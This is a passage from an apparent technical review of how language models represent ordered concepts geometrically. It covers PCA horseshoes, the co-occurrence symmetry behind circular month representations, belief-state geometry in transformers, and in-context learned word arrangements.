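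Mackey and colleagues estimated the tangent space in two ways. The first applied PCA to an activation's nearest neighbours in a stored collection. The second took directions between neighbouring input embeddings and used the network's derivatives to calculate how small input changes along those directions would move the activation.

They tested both estimates on a small network with a 16-dimensional residual stream. The network learned to add numbers modulo 53, which means starting again from 0 after 52, and to reproduce a separate list of eight numbers, most of them zero. It stored the numbers to be added on two circles. With the estimate based on derivatives, keeping only the tangent part of each activation preserved the network's ability to reproduce the list almost perfectly but reduced addition to chance. Keeping only the perpendicular part preserved addition but badly damaged the ability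 to reproduce the list. The estimate based on neighbours was noisier, partly because the nearest activations sometimes came from a different part of the manifold.

The method does not need a list of shapes, but it depends on the choice of origin and inner product. Its success with circles may not carry over to features that vary in strength, such as the cone-shaped weekday feature. Moving a point on a cone directly away from the tip keeps it on the cone. If the tip is at the origin, every point therefore lies in its own tangent space, and the method would count the whole feature as linear. In three language models, Mackey and colleagues found that most of the content they could interpret was in the tangent part, except in some tasks with known curved geometry. Some of that content could come from cones, so the result does not show that the content lies along single directions.

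### Ordered data and the horseshoe

PCA can produce a curve even when the data contain only an ordering. *Uncovering the Horseshoe Effect in Microbial Analyses* describes how ecological samples taken along a gradient appear as a curve in PCA plots. This is called the horseshoe effect if the ends of the curve bend towards each other, and the arch effect if they do not. Holmes, Diaconis and Goel (2008) analysed the pattern in other dimensionality reduction methods in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*.

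An imaginary model shows how PCA can produce a misleading curve. Each year's activation is the previous year's plus a step of length 1, and every step is at right angles to all the others. For a long series of years, the positions on the first two principal components are proportional to cos(πt) and cos(2πt), where t runs from 0 to 1 over the series. Since cos(2πt) = 2cos²(πt) − 1, the plot is a parabola. The two components hold 76 per cent of the variance, so the plot looks trustworthy, but the real path turns through 90 degrees at every step. A U-shaped plot of the years of the twentieth century, which Tiblias and colleagues list among known results, could arise in the same way.

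Centring the data by subtracting the average does not prevent this. *Impact of Data Preprocessing on Integrative Matrix Factorization of Single Cell Data* reports that centring removed arches from cell-line data, but the parabola above appears in centred data.

*Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data* found a horseshoe pattern in simulated data that formed an ordered band, but not in data that formed separate blocks. A horseshoe is therefore evidence that neighbouring values have similar activations, but weak evidence that the activations themselves follow a smooth arch.

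Shuffling the labels cannot rule out a horseshoe, because the order behind it is real. A better control is to remove one value, such as a year, and predict its activation as the midpoint between its neighbours. In the imaginary model, this prediction is always wrong by 0.71 of a step. For twelve months evenly spaced on a circle, it is wrong by 0.26 of a step. A circle fitted to the other eleven months would predict the missing one exactly.

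An open horseshoe can also look like a ring with a small gap. To tell them apart, David and Fomin divide the distance between the first and last values by the typical distance between neighbours, which gives 1 for an evenly spaced ring. They gave Gemma a new order for the weekdays. The ratio was 2.09 when the prompt only listed the days and 1.09 when it also stated that the first day came after the last.

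### Averages and single activations

*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) points out that even when the centroids form a smooth curve, the activations for each value may be widely scattered or form several clumps.

Suppose the weekday centroids lie on a unit circle in 4,096 dimensions, and each activation differs from its centroid by a random error of about 0.1 in every dimension. A typical activation is 6.4 away from its centroid, more than three times the circle's diameter. The average of 400 activations for the same day is typically only 0.32 away from that day's centroid, so the averages still trace a recognisable circle. Within the plane of the circle, the typical error of a single activation is 0.14, so a layer that reads only from this plane could distinguish the days. If an error of the same total size lay entirely in the plane, the averages would form about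 as clear a circle, but the activations for different days would overlap almost completely.

The remedy is to score individual activations that were not used to compute the averages, as Tiblias and colleagues do with their stress score. Kumar and colleagues also model individual activations and estimate a separate spread for each value.

### Order that comes from the prompt

Bhalla and colleagues obtained curves for ages, temperatures, days and colours in Llama 3.1 8B by filling one template per concept with different values. Little else varies between such prompts, so the concept is bound to dominate the leading components. In ordinary text, the same concept might account for very little of the variance.

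A prompt can also determine the order in which a model arranges concepts. David and Fomin gave Gemma-4 31B a scrambled order for the weekdays, then compared the distances between the days' centroids with the number of steps between the days. The rank correlation was 0.87 when steps were counted in the scrambled order and −0.03 when they were counted in calendar order. The final words of a prompt can change the shape as well. Tiblias and colleagues used the same kind of sentences with different endings. They found a circle when the ending concerned the order of the dates and clusters when it concerned the season.

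Researchers can test for such effects by changing the template. David and Fomin averaged over 36 questions for each day, then repeated the measurement with prompts that only mentioned the day or placed it in a short story. In Gemma, the correlation was still higher for the scrambled order than for the calendar order, by 0.52 and 0.46 respectively. The scrambled order therefore came from the rule at the start of the prompt, which all the versions shared, rather than from the questions.

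### Maps that can fit anything

A cubic spline always passes through its centroids, so a perfect fit there is not evidence of a curve. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Denis Sutter and colleagues, makes a similar point by proving that non-linear maps between activations and the steps of an algorithm can match almost any network to any algorithm. The proof uses something like a look-up table. If different inputs always produce different activations, a map can identify the input from its activation, calculate the value the algorithm would have at a given step and store it in coordinates reserved for it. When a researcher replaces this value with one from another input, the map can select an activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts, and the researcher then attributes the map's calculation to the network.

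Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with Pythia language models on sentences in which one person gives something to another. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm's predictions 100 per cent of the time, even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close only in a fully trained model. Restricting the map to linear functions therefore prevents most of these false matches, but it also rules out any non-linear representation. They found no principled way to decide how much freedom a map should have.

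Even a linear map can overfit when a concept has few values. If the centroids of the seven weekdays span six dimensions, a linear map plus a constant can send them to any seven positions in a plane, in any order. Engels and colleagues fitted their weekday circle with only five components, but five components would still explain, on average, five-sixths of the variance of a random arrangement.

Shuffling the labels can show whether the fitted map supplied the order of the days, depending on how researchers shuffle them. When Tiblias and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B, the score fell from 2.17 with the true labels to 0.47 with random ones. If prompts about Monday all receive different labels, a drop like this shows only that the day can be read from the activations. If they all receive Thursday's label, the days remain readable and only their order changes, so an equally good fit would then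 mean that the map had supplied the order. David and Fomin used no fitted map and compared the distances between centroids with all 5,040 possible orders of the days. The order stated in the prompt tied for best with 14 others, nearly all of which were the same cycle with a different starting day or direction.

Testing a map on held-out values can show that it is acting as a look-up table, but only if those values were absent from its training data. The non-linear maps of Sutter and colleagues worked on new sentences containing names from their training data, but failed when every name was new.

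## How the statistics of text produce circles and curves

Models of different designs and sizes represent months as a loop and years as a curved line, which suggests a cause outside any one model. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace these shapes to how often pairs of words occur near each other in the text the models learn from.

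### From word counts to vectors

The argument starts with a table that has one row and one column for every word. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i in a body of text, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur within 16 words of each other, with closer pairs counting for more. For unrelated words, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The table records the departure from this:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

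Each entry lies between −2 and 2 and is 0 for unrelated words. An entry of 0.6 means that two words occur together 1.86 times as often as they would by chance.

Word2vec, a method from 2013, learns one fixed embedding for each word from such pairs. An earlier paper by Karkada and others showed that these embeddings are approximately the ones whose dot products best reproduce M. They can be calculated from the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers v that multiplying by M only rescales, so that Mv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. If every eigenvector has length 1, a word's nth coordinate is its entry in the nth eigenvector multiplied by √λₙ. An embedding with d dimensions uses the eigenvectors with the d largest eigenvalues.

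Karkada and colleagues then assume that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so January and February should have the same entry as November and December. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount leaves the entry unchanged.

### Twelve months

Suppose the table for the months has these invented entries:

| Months apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
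|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry C | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Give January the angle 0°, February 30° and so on, and let v be the list of the twelve cosines. To multiply the table by v, take the row for a month at angle θ. The two months that lie d steps before and after it contribute

C(d)[cos(θ − 30°d) + cos(θ + 30°d)] = 2C(d) cos(30°d) cos θ.

Every contribution is a multiple of cos θ, so the table only rescales v, and v is an eigenvector. Its eigenvalue is

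λ = 1 + 2(0.6 cos 30° + 0.4 cos 60° + 0.3 cos 90° + 0.2 cos 120° + 0.1 cos 150°) + 0.1 cos 180° = 1.97.

The list of sines has the same eigenvalue. The same calculation with larger angles shows that waves that complete several cycles a year are also eigenvectors.

| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Components | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.97 | 2 | 51% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 2 | 13% |
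| 4 | 0.40 | 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 2 | 6% |
| 6 | 0.30 | 1 | 4% |

The constant list is also an eigenvector, with eigenvalue 4.3, but PCA removes it by subtracting the average. The first two principal components are therefore the yearly cosine and sine. Scaling each to length 1 and multiplying by √1.97 puts the months at (0.57 cos θ, 0.57 sin θ), in order around a circle of radius 0.57. The third component can be 0.32 cos 2θ.

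| Month | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.57 | 0 | 0.32 |
| February | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| March | 0.29 | 0.50 | −0.16 |
| April | 0 | 0.57 | −0.32 |
| July | −0.57 | 0 | 0.32 |
| October | 0 | −0.57 | −0.32 |

The third coordinate is high in January and July and low in April and October, which bends the circle into a saddle. Any table with the same symmetry has these waves as eigenvectors, and its entries determine only the waves' sizes. The yearly wave comes first here because the entries get smaller as the months get further apart.

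Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the calculation with real counts from 17 million words of Wikipedia. Replacing each entry in the months' table with the average for its interval accounted for 87 per cent of the variation. The leading eigenvalues were 2.17, 1.59, 0.88 and 0.76, whereas exact symmetry would make them two equal pairs. The months' positions predicted from the averages had a mean cosine of 0.96 with their positions in the embeddings, compared with 0.35 with shuffled labels. The word "may" is also a verb and occurred 19,115 times, about six times as often as any other month's name, so the researchers kept only the 3,129 uses that looked like dates. With all the uses included, the cosine was 0.90.

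### Why years bend and ripple

Years do not wrap around. A year in the middle of the range has neighbours on both sides, but the first and last years have them on only one, so the cancellation that works for months fails near the ends. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for entries that fall exponentially with the interval, as they approximately do for years on Wikipedia. If the position x runs from −1 to 1 and the entries are e^(−|x − x′|/σ), the components are still waves, but they no longer complete whole numbers of cycles:

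a₁ sin(k₁x), a₂ cos(k₂x), a₃ sin(k₃x), …, with aₙ = √(2σ/(1 + σ²kₙ²)).

Each wave also has its average subtracted and is scaled to a standard size. The conditions at the ends determine the frequencies kₙ.

With σ = 1, for example, the first three frequencies are 2.03, 3.29 and 4.91, and their components account for 45, 20 and 9 per cent of the variance. The first component rises through most of the range, while the second is high in the middle and low at both ends, so plotting them against each other gives an arch. The first component peaks at x = 0.77 and then falls by a tenth, which turns the ends of the arch slightly inwards, as in the horseshoes that PCA produces from other ordered data. The third component crosses zero three times and adds a ripple to the curve, and later components add smaller, faster ripples.

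A linear probe can read a date from a curve because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, as in a Fourier series. For evenly spaced values that wrap around, Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error of the best probe using r components falls at least as fast as about 1/r. For positions on a two-dimensional map, the guaranteed rate is 1/√r. In word embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020, the error fell at about the predicted rate.

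### The fit to real models

Karkada and colleagues tested the predictions on word embeddings from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and on the language model Gemma 2 2B. They gave Gemma phrases such as "The month of the year is January" and "In the year 1776" and recorded the residual stream at the last token. In both cases, the months formed a closed loop and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open, rippling curve, as predicted.

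The two tests support different parts of the argument. Karkada and colleagues calculated the word embeddings directly from the table, as Storan and colleagues did, so their match shows that the table is close to symmetric but does not test whether training produces such embeddings. Gemma learned its representations by predicting text, so its loop is better evidence that the explanation applies to language models, although the comparison is mainly visual.

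For the 48 contiguous US states, the researchers assumed that co-occurrence falls with geographical distance. The leading components should then vary slowly across the map, and they did in the word embeddings, in Gemma and in a separate text-embedding model. This test was looser, since the researchers chose the two constants in the formula by eye and left out Gemma's first component because it distinguished states whose names take two tokens.

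Some of the mismatches have identifiable causes. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about them that those years break the symmetry. Gemma processes numbers digit by digit, which makes its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 unusually similar. The theory also predicts the relative sizes of the components better than their absolute sizes. Its simple form assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, but the real table has about as many negative as positive ones.

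### Deleting the evidence

The circle comes from more than just the sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues set the table's entry for every pair of months to 0, as if the months were unrelated, and recalculated embeddings of 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order (the researchers left May out of the analysis), and the dot products between their embeddings were close to the original values of the deleted entries.

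Other words had preserved the information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose each word i has a favourite time of year tᵢ, and its frequency at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)[1 + g(t − tᵢ)],

where g is a symmetric bump that averages zero over the year. If words occur independently once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year gives

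P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)[1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)],

where K depends only on the gap between the two words' favourite times. The symmetry therefore holds for all seasonal words, not just for months. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of such words, while deleting the months' co-occurrences changes only 144 entries. With enough seasonal words, the leading eigenvectors hardly move.

An embedding with enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table exactly would also reproduce the zeros. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the embedding has to keep the patterns that many words share, and these patterns restore the missing entries.

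In a smaller test, the researchers kept only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words. These words were enough to recover the order of the months, but number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help. A model could therefore arrange the months in a circle even if its training text never mentioned two months together.

### Distance along the curve

In an earlier account, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, start from the concept instead of the text. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two of them. For dates, this is the number of days separating them by the shorter way round the year. They then make two assumptions about the unit vector φ(z) that represents a value z:

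- Each value has its own vector, and the vector changes continuously with the value.
- For nearby values, the cosine similarity of their vectors is g(d²), where d is the distance between the values and g is a smooth function that decreases at zero.

The first assumption implies that the vectors form a shape with the same connections as the set of values, so a cycle of values becomes a loop, though it may be distorted. The second assumption determines lengths along the loop. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine. Since g(0) = 1, this is about −2g′(0)d² for a small step, where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero, so the step's length is about √(−2g′(0)) × d. These lengths add up, so distance along the curve is proportional to distance between the values, even if the curve bends through many dimensions.

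The researchers tested this on colour names and dates, using an OpenAI text-embedding model, and on years of the twentieth century, using activations from GPT-2 small. They isolated the years with a sparse autoencoder. To estimate the distance between two points along a curve, they linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest path through the links.

| Concept | Assumed distance | Result |
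|---|---|---|
| Years | Order only | Kendall 0.97, Spearman over 0.99 |
| Years | Difference in years | No regular linear relation |
| Years | Difference in log(2019 − year) | Pearson 0.99 |
| Dates | Days round the year | Pearson 0.97 |
| Colours | Angle on the colour wheel | Weakly plausible |

The Kendall and Spearman figures are rank correlations between the years and their positions along the curve. A Kendall correlation of 0.97 means that about 98.5 per cent of pairs of years are in the right order. Rank correlations cannot distinguish the logarithmic scale from the ordinary one, because both put the years in the same order. The Pearson correlations compare distances, and they are higher for a scale on which recent years are further apart. Such a scale is natural for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, but the researchers adopted it after the ordinary scale had failed on the same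 data, so it needs to be tested on another model.

The result for years also conflicts with translation symmetry, under which a ten-year gap would have the same length anywhere in the century. The symmetry may hold approximately for Wikipedia but not for GPT-2's training text, or the later layers may have changed the scale.

The two theories also differ for very small steps. In Karkada and colleagues' exponential table, similarity falls in proportion to the interval, not to its square. Halving the interval therefore shortens each step by a factor of only √2, so the measured length of the path keeps growing as the dates get closer together. The difference disappears if only a few components are kept, because a sum of a few waves is smooth. Modell and colleagues generally had to project onto a few dimensions before the distances matched. They suggest that the remaining components capture kinds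 of similarity that their simple distances leave out, but ripples could also contribute.

### Correlated features in superposition

Circles can also appear when a network has to compress many features. In the superposition experiments of Elhage, Hume and colleagues, overlap between features was mostly a nuisance, so the network spread their directions apart. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on correlated features. Each input was a list of 10,000 zeros and ones recording which words occurred in a passage of Wikipedia.

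Overlap between words' directions can help when the words are correlated. "December" and "Christmas" often occur in the same passage, so if their directions overlap, the presence of "December" helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". In a network that compressed each list to 1,000 numbers, the directions for the months formed a circle, with seasonal words next to the months they accompany. A linear read-out without the ReLU recovered the months with an R² of 0.98.

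Twelve artificial features with cyclic correlations formed a circle when the network had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, they formed opposite pairs, as in the earlier superposition experiments, and with twelve they were orthogonal. A penalty on large weights also favours overlap, because giving each of n features its own direction of length 1 makes the squared weights add up to n, while projecting them all onto m shared components makes them add up to only m.

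Word2vec embeddings would still form a circle if they had more dimensions, because their dot products have to reproduce the co-occurrence table. Prieto and colleagues' network only has to reproduce its inputs, which it does best with separate directions when it has enough dimensions for them. The same text can therefore lead to different geometry under different training objectives.

They also produced a map from data without any correlations, by training a small network on a task that required one. The network learned to give the compass direction from one US city to another, using 1,000 cities and seeing each pair only once. A linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent when they kept only the activation directions that held the coordinates, and to 22 per cent when they removed only those directions.

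### What a circle is evidence of

A circle or a map can thus come from word counts or from the demands of a task, and the shape alone is not enough to tell which. Since a circle of months can be predicted from simple word counts, finding one in a language model is not evidence of a special mechanism for calendar arithmetic. GPT-2 has such circles but answers calendar arithmetic questions no better than chance. Similarly, *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that many kinds of model learn number embeddings with periodic patterns. The patterns persisted through every change to the training data, but only some of the models cleanly encoded remainders, which are the basis of modular arithmetic.

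A model can learn a circle from word counts and still go on to calculate with it, but only interventions can show whether it does. An arrangement that the counts do not predict would be better evidence of additional processing. One example is the scrambled weekday order that Gemma-4 adopted from David and Fomin's prompts.

The derivation for months and years needs values with a position on a line, a circle or a map, but other symmetries lead to other shapes. In Nava and Wyart's idealised tree of concepts, swapping two sibling branches leaves the table unchanged. The eigenvectors then contrast one branch with its sibling, which is why the leading components separate plants from animals. Storan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales. Moving all the chords up or down in pitch, or turning them upside down, leaves their co-occurrences roughly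 unchanged, and from this they derive the circle of fifths that musicians use to order keys. The theory predicts no particular shape for families of words without such a symmetry, and Storan and colleagues caution that there will be many of these.

The theory also says little about what happens as activations pass through a deep model. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, tried to predict each token's average activation at every layer without running the model on text. They replaced attention with a fixed table of how much each token attends to each other token on average, and compared this with a table of co-occurrence counts. The predictions had these mean cosines with the true averages:

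| Replacement for attention | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own average attention | 0.907 | 0.830 |
| Co-occurrence counts | 0.834 | 0.724 |
| No other tokens | 0.797 | 0.686 |

Using counts worked better than ignoring other tokens but clearly worse than using the model's own average attention. Even that average leaves out anything a model computes from a particular sentence.

Karkada and colleagues report that when Gemma receives the names of the months alone, "May" stays out of place on the circle through all the layers. When the prompt is "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades from layer to layer. A single table of counts cannot produce this change, because it gives "May" the same entries in every sentence.

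## Geometry that depends on the context

A token's activation depends on the text before it, so the activation's location in activation space can represent what that text implies about something the model never sees directly. The clearest cases come from artificial text, where researchers know the hidden cause and can calculate what the text implies about it.

### Beliefs in a triangle

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on the output of a hidden Markov model, a system that moves at random among hidden states and emits a token at each move. This one had three states and three tokens, A, B and C. The transformer saw only the tokens. An ideal observer who knew the system's rules would predict the next token by tracking the probability of each state. These probabilities are called a belief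 state.

For each token x, a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability that the system, when in state i (the row), emits x and moves to state j (the column). If the row vector η is the current belief, Bayes' rule gives the belief after token x as

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The matrix for A has rows (0.765, 0.00375, 0.00375), (0.0425, 0.0675, 0.00375) and (0.0425, 0.00375, 0.0675). Starting from equal beliefs, ηT⁽ᴬ⁾ is a third of the column totals, or (0.85, 0.075, 0.075)/3. These entries add up to 1/3, which is the probability of seeing A. Dividing by it gives the new belief, (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Further tokens update it in the same way.

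| Tokens so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, B | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| B, A | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

The three probabilities add up to 1, so every belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each token's update maps the triangle to a smaller one inside it. The three possible tokens give three smaller triangles, the next token puts three still smaller ones inside each of those, and so on. Over long sequences, the possible beliefs form a fractal.

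Shai and colleagues calculated the correct belief for every input and fitted a linear map from the final layer's 64-dimensional residual stream to these beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. A map fitted to 20 per cent of the data also worked on the other 80 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs and fitted the map again, it sent every activation to the centre of the triangle.

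In this system, however, the next-token probabilities already determine the belief. For example, the probability that the next token is A is 0.114 + 0.659 × the probability of state 1. A network that predicted the next token perfectly would need this information anyway. The researchers therefore trained another transformer on a system that emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ, and repeats. This system has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. Distances between the mapped activations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The comparison is biased towards beliefs, because the researchers had fitted the map to them, but the gap is large. The researchers had to join the activations of all layers to recover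 the full arrangement, because no single layer contained it.

They did not test whether the network uses these positions to update its predictions. The task does not require a linear arrangement, since someone had built a transformer by hand that solved the two-bit problem without one.

### Separate beliefs about separate causes

Text usually has more than one hidden cause, and a joint belief about several causes takes up many dimensions. Suppose two independent coins land heads with probabilities p and q. A joint belief consists of the probabilities of all four outcomes, such as pq for two heads. As p and q vary, these probabilities form a curved surface in three dimensions. Storing p and q separately takes only two dimensions and loses no information as long as the coins remain independent.

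Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a transformer learns one joint belief about several independent systems or a separate belief about each. They ran five such systems in parallel, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, and merged their outputs into one of 432 tokens, so a token's label did not reveal its five parts. A joint belief would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, and five separate beliefs in 5 × 2 = 10. Capturing 95 per cent of the variance in the activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after, whereas joint beliefs would have needed 135. Each system had its own plane in the activations, and the five planes were nearly orthogonal. Larger models with 480 dimensions, enough for the joint belief, gave similar results.

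The output format may partly explain this. When the parts are independent, a token's log probability is a sum of one term per part, and here such sums vary in only 12 dimensions. A final layer therefore needs few dimensions to predict perfectly.

An experiment with noise gives better evidence that the network tends to store beliefs separately. The researchers replaced a share of the tokens with random ones, which carry no information about any of the five systems, while each genuine token carries information about all of them. Because an observer can't tell the two kinds apart, the correct beliefs about the five systems become correlated, so storing them separately loses information. At every noise level, the activations still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. At higher noise levels, they later spread into more dimensions as the network learned to predict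 better.

### The mean and spread of a list of numbers

These small transformers learned only from the artificial systems. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, looked for beliefs in a pretrained language model, Llama 3.2 1B. They gave it lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as "533,460,689,432". The model has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities directly give its predicted distribution. After about 100 numbers, the prediction closely matched the true distribution.

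The researchers first varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, then the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. The activations for each series followed a smooth, clearly curved path, and the two paths were roughly at right angles. Similar curves appeared in other language models.

If the activations stored mean and spread in separate subspaces, as with the five systems above, the position for any combination of mean and spread would be a central point plus one displacement for each. Sarfati and colleagues found that such sums did not match the actual positions. One likely reason is that the effect of the mean on the prediction depends on the spread. Moving the mean by 50 barely changes a wide distribution but almost completely changes a narrow one.

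They also switched the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The mean of the model's prediction followed quickly, while its standard deviation grew and then took about 300 tokens to return to 100. An observer who assumed that all the numbers came from one normal distribution would adapt much more slowly, still predicting a mean of about 392 and a standard deviation of about 196 after 300 new numbers. The model's predictions therefore rule out that kind of observer, but not one who allowed for sudden changes, who would also adapt quickly. The wider prediction is ambiguous too, because it could reflect either a belief that the numbers are more spread out or uncertainty about their mean.

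### Linear field probes

A belief may need more than the single number that an ordinary linear probe gives, such as a score for every possible mean. Yocum, Allen and colleagues, in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, introduced linear field probes for features of this kind. A field probe assigns a direction Ψ(μ) to every value μ and computes

f(x, μ) = x·Ψ(μ).

For a fixed activation x, this gives a function of μ. As μ varies, Ψ(μ) traces a shape, and Yocum and colleagues proved that this shape determines which functions the probe can read. For example, if Ψ(μ) = (cos μ, sin μ), the activation (a, b) gives a cos μ + b sin μ, which has only one peak, so the probe could not read a belief divided between two opposite values.

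Sarfati and colleagues trained a classifier with one direction for each of nine means, from 300 to 700. Its accuracy on test data rose from 0.87 at the first layer to 0.99 at the last. They also compared the directions and found that neighbouring means had similar ones. They could estimate the direction for 350 from the others without training on it. A probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 also worked on nearby pairs of means but increasingly failed on more distant ones. Unrelated categories such as cats, dogs and horses would not show this continuous order. The order is in the directions used to read the mean, and the activations may store the mean differently.

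An independent reproduction confirmed the curves, the high accuracy, the similarity of neighbouring directions and the local transfer. But the estimated directions matched the trained ones much less well than originally reported, even with the original team's code. The original work also reported that the probe directions occupy fewer dimensions at the last layer. This drop disappeared when the reproduction used a different training algorithm, so it is at least partly a product of how the probes are trained.

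The curves also matter for changing the model's output. Sarfati and colleagues moved activations for a mean of 300 halfway along the straight line towards those for 700. This should have given a mean of 500 with the standard deviation still at 100, but the predicted distribution became much wider. When they followed a spline through the average activations for intermediate means, the standard deviation stayed close to 100. The reproduction found the same difference. Steering with the field probe also preserved the spread better than a single probe direction did, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

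The straight path fails because of how this model produces its predictions, which researchers had to discover by experiment. The widening does not follow from the mathematics of normal distributions. Averaging the logits of two normal distributions with means 300 and 700, each with a standard deviation of 100, gives exactly a normal distribution with mean 500 and the same standard deviation. Averaging their probabilities would instead give two peaks and a standard deviation of about 224.

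### Familiar words in new places

In the number task, the prompt selects a position on a curve. A prompt can also change how the model's representations of words are arranged. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Core Francisco Park (not Kiho Park, who studied concept hierarchies), Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" on a grid. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a random walk on the grid, a list in which each word is a neighbour of the one before, and averaged each word's activations over the last 50 tokens. With enough context, the first two principal components showed the grid. In a similar test with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but on opposite sides by layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

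To measure the change, the researchers used the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the average activation of word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours are close together. It would also be zero if all the words shared one position, so they repeated the measurement with standardised activations and found a similar, though noisier, decline. They proved that if the energy is as low as possible without such a collapse, the first two principal components draw the graph in a standard way. For a ring, these components are the same cosine and sine waves that word statistics produce for the months.

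The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions, scored by the total probability given to valid neighbours, began to improve rapidly. Simple copying does not explain this improvement well. On a grid of 25 words, a model that succeeded whenever it had seen the current word before would score about 87 per cent after 50 words. Llama's score rose slowly at first and then faster, and the turning point came later for larger grids.

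The usual arrangement of familiar concepts can persist even when the context gives them a new one. When Park and colleagues put the weekdays on a ring in a new order, the first two components still showed the calendar order, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. This is weaker evidence that context changes the geometry than the grid is, because the calendar order alone could produce a second ring. That ring would have two cycles per week and arrange the days as Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. A new order is convincing only if it differs from this one. Gemma-4 did adopt the scrambled order in David and Fomin's prompts.

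### Using the new arrangement

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could use the arrangement for anything besides predicting the next step of a walk. They gave four open models (three sizes of Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 13B) walks on grids and sequences of neighbouring pairs on lines.

The first test changed only where the walk appeared. When it was at the start of the models' own reply, they reliably continued it with a valid neighbour. When it was in the user's message, with a few formatting tokens between it and the answer, they often failed. The models arranged the words about equally well in both cases, so a poorer arrangement does not explain the failures.

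The second test added examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the word two rows below it, and asked the model to apply the rule to a new word. The models reached about 40 per cent accuracy on the smaller, 16-word grid and generally did poorly elsewhere. For the rule "one row below", choosing a neighbour seen in the walk at random would give about 30 per cent on a grid. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead of a walk, some models scored above 75 per cent on the smaller grid, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The map was also less clear in the activations of words in the examples than in those of the same words in the walk. Lepori and colleagues call the arrangements largely inert, meaning that researchers can decode them but the models do not use them for the task.

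They also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and smaller versions of both, which write out their reasoning before answering. Some of these models did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models applied the rule almost perfectly when given the coordinates. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may perform differently.

### How context moves a word

Ordinary phrases that don't define a new arrangement also move words' activations. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* measured this movement for about 1,000 words in 23 models from six families. It compared a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept:" followed by the word, with five prompts that directed attention to the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it. A word's displacement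 is its activation in one of these five prompts minus its activation in the neutral prompt, and the displacements of all the words form a displacement field.

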